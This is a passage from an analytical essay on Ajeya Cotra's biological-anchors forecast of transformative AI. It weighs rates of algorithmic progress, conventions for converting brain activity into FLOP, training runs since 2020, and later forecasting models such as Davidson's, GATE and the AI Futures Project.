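One comparison shows why the range is so wide. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. If that reduction came from a month of algorithmic progress, a year at the same rate would reduce the computation needed by a factor of more than 200 million. The difference must mostly reflect how the two companies used their computation, so a few pairs of models can't establish a rate of progress.

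In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated that the computation needed to match an earlier model's performance falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Such catch-up progress is easier than achieving something for the first time, because a later developer knows that the result is possible and can train on the outputs of larger models. The comparison doesn't count those larger models' own training computation. The first transformative model would have no predecessor to catch up with, so this rate is too fast for Cotra's purpose.

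| Estimate | Gain per year | Years for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | about 1.3 | about 9 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | 3 (1.8 to 5.3) | 2.1 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 (1 to 50) | 1.3 |
| MIRI, catch-up progress only | 16 to 60 | 0.6 to 0.8 |

A threefold gain per year is the most useful central estimate, since it comes from language models and has a fairly narrow interval. But it describes how quickly developers are reducing the compute needed to train a language model to predict text, and Cotra's doubt about whether such gains carry over to a transformative model still applies.

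### Whether progress comes with time or with scale

All of these rates describe progress per year, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the progress may depend on the size of training runs instead. Some innovations save little computation in small runs but a lot in large ones. As budgets grew, the same innovations saved more, which looks like a steady flow of new ideas in yearly figures.

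The paper attributes 88% of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude, to two changes of this kind. One replaced older network designs with the transformer, which the GPT models use, and the other was the Chinchilla result on training data.

Carl Shulman and Mark Xu made similar points in the debate about Cotra's forecast. Shulman argued that hardware had contributed more than human effort to progress in AI, especially after counting software improvements that required better hardware. Xu suggested that each algorithm works well up to a certain amount of computation and then runs into steep diminishing returns. On his account, the main benefit of a new algorithm is often that it can make good use of more computation.

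*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the computing budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year. If the whole threefold yearly gain in efficiency came from that growth, each tenfold increase in computation would make algorithms about six times more efficient. Developers could then meet a tenfold larger requirement with only about 3.6 times more computation, so by this rough calculation a unit error would change the forecast less than it does in Cotra's model.

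Algorithmic progress would also slow when budgets grew more slowly. Once spending reaches Cotra's ceiling, computation grows only through cheaper chips and a larger economy, by a factor of about 1.36 a year. On the same assumption, algorithms would improve by a factor of about 1.27 a year, almost the same rate Cotra chose. That rate, though too slow for the 2020s, could turn out to be right for the 2050s. This is an extreme case, however, because at least some new ideas help at any scale.

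### A fixed error and a growing one

Rates of 1.3 and 3 times a year diverge by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, which adds up to a factor of ten in less than three years and about eleven orders of magnitude in thirty. A tenfold error in the brain figure changes a neural network anchor by 1.8 orders of magnitude, however long the forecast period, so the error in the rate becomes the larger of the two after five years.

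This assumes that algorithms can keep improving, but Cotra capped their total gain. For the medium horizon anchor, the cap is three orders of magnitude. The table below shows the year that anchor becomes affordable, using the simplified calculation from the previous section with algorithmic gains starting in 2025.

| Algorithmic progress | Cotra's brain figure | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years, up to the limit | 2044 | 2057 |
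| Threefold a year, up to the limit | 2044 | 2057 |
| Doubling every two years, no limit | 2044 | 2051 |
| Threefold a year, no limit | 2036 | 2038 |

With the limit in place, faster progress brings the date forward by only about eight months, because algorithms reach the same final efficiency at either rate and developers then have to wait for more computation. The tenfold change in the brain figure delays the date by 13 years. Without the limit, faster progress brings the date forward by about nine years, and at that faster rate the change in the brain figure delays it by only two or three years.

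This helps to explain why Alexander found the model so insensitive in 2022. In *Biological Anchors* he used a halving time of 1.5 years for algorithms, and also assumed lower spending, slower hardware progress and different weights on the anchors. These changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065. Four years later, he identified algorithmic progress as the parameter that had made the whole forecast inaccurate. The two findings can both be true, because correcting only the rate leaves Cotra's limit on the total gain in place.

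Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress now look too low. She set them when she expected three orders of magnitude to take at least twenty years, but at three times a year from 2020, algorithms would have gained two orders of magnitude by early 2024 and three by the spring of 2026. Two other explanations seem less likely: progress is about to stop for the anchors with those limits, or gains in language modelling don't count fully towards a transformative model.

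### What happened when Crox changed the numbers

Davidson's model, a successor to Cotra's that allows for AI systems speeding up AI research, gave a median of 2043 for artificial general intelligence. Crox's recalculation gave about 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Alexander attributes most of this shift to algorithms. He reports that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, but expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when they actually improved by 200%. If Cotra and Davidson forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6 times a year, as he says, the error about algorithms accounts for about three quarters of the gap between their forecast and the observed 10.7. If they forecast 2.5 times a year, as Cotra's trends after 2025 imply, the share is a little under 60%.

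But Crox changed the compute requirement as well as the growth rate. He assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the effective compute needed to automate everything from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP. Davidson's model had given 2040 as the date for full automation. Faster growth alone moved that date to late 2034, while the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032.

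The lower requirement therefore had a slightly larger effect than the faster growth. Crox cut the requirement by 3.7 orders of magnitude, about as much as a neural network anchor would fall if the brain figure fell a hundredfold. But Crox based the cut on a judgement about what existing AI could do, not on a new estimate of the brain.

Alexander notes that 2030 matches current opinion. The match is useful for checking whether the model's inputs explain why it differs from today's forecasters, but it can't show that 2030 is right.

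### Units, horizon length and rate side by side

Variance makes it possible to compare the three uncertainties directly. If they are independent, the variance of the gap between the requirement and what developers can afford after *t* years is

1.8² × Var(*u*) + Var(*h*) + *t*² × Var(*a*)

Here *u* is the unit error in the brain figure, *h* is the horizon length and *a* is the yearly gain from algorithms, all in orders of magnitude. The formula covers the neural network anchors and ignores the limits on algorithmic progress and every other source of uncertainty.

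The inputs are rough:

- The brain figure could be wrong by up to a factor of ten either way, with every value on a logarithmic scale equally likely. This is generous for units alone.
- Horizon length runs from one second to a billion seconds, with the three ranges weighted as Cotra weighted them.
- Algorithms improve by between 1.3 and 3 times a year, again with equal probability on a logarithmic scale.

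| Source of uncertainty | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Horizon length | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Rate of progress, 10 years ahead | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Rate of progress, 20 years ahead | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Rate of progress, 30 years ahead | 3.1 | 9.9 |

Ten years ahead, uncertainty about units and uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress each contribute 14% of the combined variance, and horizon length contributes the other 72%. Thirty years ahead, the share from units falls to 7%, and the rate of progress becomes the largest source at 60%. If the range for algorithmic progress reached six times a year instead of three, the rate would already contribute more than three times as much variance as units at ten years.

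Unit uncertainty matters even less for the lifetime anchor. The brain figure enters that anchor only once, so the same unit error contributes a variance of 0.33, compared with 25 for Cotra's spread of five orders of magnitude.

The brain figure matters little today partly because horizon length is so uncertain. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander cites a guess by the forecasting group AI Futures that AI systems would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before they could seriously improve themselves. If that guess narrowed horizon length to within one order of magnitude, its variance would drop from 5.5 to less than 0.1. Units would then account for nearly half of the total variance ten years ahead.

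### Why a small share of the variance can still matter

Variance measures how much an uncertainty widens the forecast, so it is a poor guide to the harm done by a systematic mistake. In the ten-year case, removing all uncertainty about units would narrow the distribution by only about 7%. But a tenfold unit error shifts the neural network anchors by 1.8 orders of magnitude and the others by one, all in the same direction. In the earlier reconstruction of Cotra's forecast, such an error moved the overall median about ten years later or six years earlier, depending on the error's direction.

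The calculation above treats the unit error and the judgement about algorithms as independent, but they are hard to separate. If a forecaster judges the efficiency of artificial designs by comparing machines with animals, a unit error also shifts that judgement, in the opposite direction. The uncertainty about efficiency then already includes the uncertainty about units, so adding the two counts the unit uncertainty twice.

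Comparisons with animals are too imprecise to establish how far this happens. Cotra thought that DeepMind's StarCraft program used about as much computation as a honeybee and seemed about as impressive. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander wondered how to compare their impressiveness, since the program and the bee do such different things.

The rate of progress doesn't have this problem, because it is a ratio and the unit cancels.

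### Yudkowsky's objection to any brain estimate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, argued in 2021 that estimates of the brain's computation are almost useless for forecasting general AI, whatever units they use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that general AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He argued that they will also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing the amounts seems reasonable only because nobody yet knows how a brain turns computation into intelligence or how the first general AI will.

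One of his examples was Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010. Moravec put the brain at 1e13 FLOP/s and forecast the growth of computing power almost exactly, but human-level AI didn't arrive. His brain figure was a hundred times lower than Cotra's, but according to *Biological Anchors* that difference would have changed his date by only a few years. He also left out the computation needed for training, which was a much larger problem. A 1e13 FLOP/s computer performs about 3e20 FLOP in a year, fourteen orders of magnitude less than the median for Cotra's medium horizon anchor.

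Yudkowsky thought Cotra's forecast could fail in the same way, because the makers of general AI would use a different method rather than a more efficient version of the current one. Cotra's forecast assumed that the computation required halves every two to three years. He argued that, at this rate, researchers using 2006 methods should have been able to match any 2021 result with about 50 times as much computation, and to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times what AlphaGo used. He found this absurd, since deep learning had barely begun in 2006.

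He was right that a single multiplier can't describe a change this large. Charlie Steiner, another participant in the debate, thought that better software could change the hardware needed for general AI by more than twenty orders of magnitude. If so, a tenfold unit error hardly matters, but neither does most of the other information in the anchors.

The chess comparison and the work on scale suggest that a yearly multiplier is more reliable between neighbouring generations of models than across several decades, because old algorithms can be only moderately worse than new ones on the problems of their own time and still be hopeless on later ones. Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy avoids this problem by assuming that developers will reach general AI by improving and scaling up current methods, without a new paradigm.

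Yudkowsky also expected new methods to bring the date forward. He thought the computation needed for training should lie somewhere between that of evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and that of a human childhood, which gets as much as possible out of each experience, and that new methods would move AI towards the childhood end. The two anchors are seventeen orders of magnitude apart, so where training falls between them matters far more than any unit convention. Units would also matter less near the childhood end because a learner as efficient as a child wouldn't need the extra data that makes the neural network anchors so sensitive to units.

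### Whether the anchors still set a bound

Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the anchors but still found them useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he treats them as a likely upper bound on how long transformative AI will take. Once developers can afford the expensive route that Cotra described, they can take it or any cheaper one they have found by then. A new paradigm that needs less computation would bring transformative AI sooner than the bound, which is compatible with the forecast.

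Yudkowsky answered that the date is a bound only if the compute-heavy route works. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. If it did, no amount of computation would turn it into general intelligence.

By 2026, Alexander thought events had supported Cotra on this point. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that scaling has mostly kept working predictably and that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described has happened. The nearest candidate was the jump around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation to answer a question. Alexander doesn't consider that a new paradigm, and it affected a quantity that Cotra's model leaves out.

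Alexander also credits Yudkowsky with concluding that the date should be earlier than Cotra forecast. Yudkowsky had argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so the date should be earlier either way. Alexander thinks the date will be earlier because current methods improved quickly. On his account, Cotra's forecast was about twenty years too late even without a new paradigm, so the main fault was in its numbers.

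If the anchors are a bound, the direction of a unit error matters as much as its size. A brain figure that is ten times too high makes the bound later than necessary, but the bound still holds. If the figure is ten times too low, the forecast date comes before developers can afford the expensive route, so the absence of transformative AI by then wouldn't show whether that route works.

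## What do the training runs made since 2020 say about the choice of units?

The lifetime anchor has already given a date that was too early. By 2025, developers had used more computation in a single training run than a brain performs in a lifetime, under any of the common estimates of the brain's computation, but nobody had clearly built transformative AI.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated that modeling the brain's mechanisms closely enough to match its performance would plausibly take 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Over the billion seconds of the lifetime anchor, that comes to 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP.

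### How large the training runs have become

Training GPT-3 took about 1e23 FLOP in 2020, according to Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten. Epoch AI estimates 2.1e25 for GPT-4 (2023), 5e25 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra (late 2023) and 4.6e26 for xAI's Grok-3 (early 2025). Grok 4, released in mid-2025, took about 5e26, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. If the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, Grok 4's training run equals 500 lifetimes of brain computation.

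No comparable estimate is available for the leading models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but larger runs were possible. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. Running at a third of its peak 16-bit speed, that data centre would perform about 4e27 FLOP in 100 days, eight times the Grok 4 total.

The estimates for individual models are also rough. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI infers the computation from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its table lists 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses a pre-training cost of about $200 million for that model, which would buy 2e26 FLOP, about three times as much, at the price xAI paid for Grok 4. The uncertainty about a recent model's training computation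 can therefore be as large as the difference between some unit conventions for the brain.

What counts as a training run is also a convention. These figures cover only the final run. OpenAI's projected 2025 spending on research computation, including experiments, was about $9 billion, which would buy 9e27 FLOP at the Grok 4 price. Epoch AI also asks whether a small model's total should include the training of a larger model that generated data for it.

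### When each threshold was passed

The table below shows when the largest known run first exceeded one lifetime of computation, and when it first exceeded a thousand lifetimes, which is Cotra's allowance for less efficient machines. The last column multiplies each run's computation by three for every year since the start of 2020, to account for gains in algorithmic efficiency. Entries marked "about" are interpolated between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

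| Brain, FLOP/s | One lifetime, FLOP | One lifetime passed | 1,000 lifetimes passed | 1,000 lifetimes passed, with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | 2019 or earlier | 2023 | about 2022 |
| 1e14 | 1e23 | 2019 | 2025 | 2023 |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | about 2021 | no known run | 2023 |
| 1e16 | 1e25 | 2023 | no known run | 2025 |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | 2025 | no known run | 2025 |

The last column depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. With threefold yearly gains, Grok 4 counts as about 2e29 FLOP in 2020 terms. With Cotra's assumed rate of about 1.3 times a year, it counts as 2e27, and the bottom two thresholds have not been reached. Cotra also limits the total gain for this anchor to a hundredfold. With threefold yearly progress up to that limit, Grok 4 counts as 5e28, which is enough for the 1e16 row but half of what the 1e17 row requires.

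An industry-wide rate may overstate algorithmic progress for Grok 4 in particular. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some observers suspect it lacked other laboratories' algorithmic improvements.

The choice of convention can no longer change the forecast for any threshold that has a year in the table, because that threshold has already been crossed. In 2020, choosing 1e17 FLOP/s instead of 1e15 would have postponed the one-lifetime threshold by about four years. Now the choice only affects how one describes what happened. The Grok 4 run matches 50,000 human lifetimes at 1e13 FLOP/s, which makes its training look extremely wasteful, but only five at 1e17.

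### Was the anchor wrong, or the conversion?

The simplest explanation is that the amount of computation a human brain does in a lifetime was not enough to train a transformative model with the methods developers had. Cotra expected this, and thought the lifetime anchor could be right only if a model much smaller than the brain were enough, or if a large model could learn about as efficiently as a child.

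Large models have not become that efficient with data. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8e25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B implies about 16 trillion tokens. Cotra equates GPT-3's 300 billion tokens with 100 lifetimes of reading, which puts Llama's training data at more than 5,000 lifetimes. This comparison doesn't use an estimate of the brain's computation, so it counts against the anchor however brain activity is converted into operations.

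A lifetime of brain computation would exceed the Grok 4 run only if the brain performed more than 5e17 FLOP/s, or 2e20 with algorithmic gains included. Both figures are above Carlsmith's range, and defending the lifetime anchor by arguing for them would take a much larger correction than a tenfold change in the number of FLOP per synaptic event. Carlsmith thought it less than 10% likely that matching the brain requires more than 1e21 FLOP/s, and found the arguments for figures below his range stronger than those for figures above it.

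Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to *run* a human-level system, given the right software, and warned that the software might be very hard to create. The absence of such a system therefore doesn't show that his figure is too low, since a developer could have a thousand times the necessary hardware and still not know how to train the model.

### Could the threshold have been about right?

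It is also possible that the threshold was roughly right and today's systems are close to the target. Cotra's adjusted lifetime median was 1e28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year since, xAI passed that median in 2025 with Grok-3.

The systems of 2026 make this harder to dismiss than it was a few years ago. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar interactive environments. However, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the 99.9% came from a set-up with context-management features designed by OpenAI. In the foundation's standard set-up, Astra scored 62.7%.

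The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, disputed that Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). The disagreement is partly about definitions. Cotra's target avoids some of it because she defined transformative AI by its effect on the world. Economic growth has not risen tenfold, though that effect could come years after the technology.

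The timing is weak evidence for the lifetime anchor, even if Astra is close to the target. Grok-3 and Grok 4 crossed the threshold without standing out from models that used less computation. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training computation. New post-training methods, which improve a model after it has learned to predict text, let developers match earlier performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. Progress of that kind could bring a system close to the target even if a lifetime was the wrong starting point.

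The data comparison makes it most convincing that the anchor was too low, which is the first explanation. We can't rule out a near miss until we see how current systems affect the economy. The case for a much larger brain figure is the weakest of the three.

### How much the absence of transformative AI reveals about units

Cotra ruled out requirements that developers had already met in 2020. The same argument can be applied to the training runs made since then, to see whether it makes one brain figure more likely than another. The calculation below uses the earlier rough reconstruction of her forecast, treats Grok 4's training run as 2e29 FLOP in 2020 terms and assumes that no current system is transformative.

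| Brain and worm figures | Probability of a requirement below 2e29 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Ten times lower | 19% |
| Cotra's | 11% |
| Ten times higher | 6% |

The forecast's probability of no transformative AI at this level of computation was 81% with the low figure and 94% with the high one. Someone who had considered the two figures equally likely should now give the high one a probability of about 54%.

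The training runs made since 2020 barely favor either of two estimates that differ by a factor of 100. Forecasters have learned a great deal from these runs about how fast computation grows, but hardly anything about how to convert a synaptic event into FLOP, because Cotra put most of her probability on anchors that developers have not reached under any of these conventions.

### The anchors still ahead

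The next table shows how many orders of magnitude remain between Grok 4's training compute and the medians of those anchors. The last two columns include algorithmic gains and show the gap if the biological figure is ten times lower or higher. For the evolution anchor, that figure is the worm's.

| Anchor | Median, FLOP | Gap in raw computation | Gap with better algorithms | Ten times lower | Ten times higher |
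|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 4.3 | 1.7 | passed | 3.5 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 11.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 12.7 |

For the short horizon anchor, whether training runs have already passed the threshold depends on the convention. A brain figure of 1e14 FLOP/s lowers the median 63-fold to about 1.6e29 FLOP, slightly less than the adjusted figure for Grok 4. A brain figure of 1e16 FLOP/s puts the median three and a half orders of magnitude above Grok 4. A slightly slower rate of algorithmic progress would reverse the "passed" entry.

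According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Combined with threefold annual gains from better algorithms, effective computation grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, training runs would reach the medium horizon median around the end of 2029. A tenfold change in the estimate of the brain's computation would move that date by about a year and a half.

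But Epoch AI also finds that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. If Grok 4 cost about $500 million, a run at the end of 2029 would cost more than $100 billion at that rate. If developers are unwilling to spend that much, the forecast date moves later, and the choice of convention changes it by more years.

Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, thinks Cotra's anchors match both how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go. The medium horizon anchor fits best. But this is an impression, and someone judging by feel might find a gap of three or seven orders of magnitude just as reasonable.

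### Which current forecasts still use the brain

The convention for converting brain activity into computer operations can change a forecast only if the forecaster still uses a brain estimate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Project's model and traces its predecessors from Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who compared computers directly with the brain, to Cotra and then to two later models.

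Tom Davidson's takeoff model took its training requirement from the same method as Cotra's. Updated with recent data on computation and algorithms, it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The choice of units can still change the date in the original version. When Crox lowered the model's training requirement, the date moved by about two years per order of magnitude, so a tenfold change in the brain figure, carried through all the anchors, would move it by three to four years. The same change wouldn't affect the date in Crox's own version, because his requirement isn't based on the brain.

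The other is GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy. It also uses the biological approach for its requirement, and the AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, discussed evolution and the brain's efficiency as evidence about the requirement.

*GATE* (2025) lets users change how much effective compute full automation requires. If effective compute grows 10 to 15 times a year, each tenfold change in that requirement moves the date of full automation by about a year, and by more once growth slows. Epoch AI cautions that the outputs depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch's own predictions. It considers the numbers much less reliable than the general patterns.

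Epoch AI has another model with almost the same structure as Cotra's but a different source for the requirement. It combines investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress with a requirement from Epoch AI's "direct approach", which extrapolates how closely language models can imitate human text as their training computation grows. This requirement is based on machine operations, so no one has to convert a synapse into FLOP. Counting a multiply-accumulate as one operation instead of two changes the requirement and the available computation by the same factor. Hardware precision can still matter if the price and the requirement assume different formats.

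The AI Futures Project now relies even less on biology. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that by 2025 benchmark trends had become better evidence about the requirement than comparisons with the brain. It extrapolates METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, and adjusts the trend for changes in the growth of computation and for how much AI speeds up research. Its median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2032.

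Its authors also give some weight to revenue in their overall views. Frontier AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year in late 2025, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031. Neither the revenue trend nor the task measurements use an estimate of the brain's computation, so changing how synaptic activity is converted into computer operations would not change these dates.

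Conventions about hardware could still have a small effect on the AI Futures model, because it uses the growth of training computation. If an analyst mistook a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit chip speeds for a real doubling of computation, the error would equal about five months of growth at a fivefold yearly rate. To use the coding trend, the analyst must also judge how long a task an AI system must complete before it can replace a laboratory's programmers. That threshold is as debatable as the number of FLOP in a synaptic event, but researchers can revise it as they watch systems approach it.
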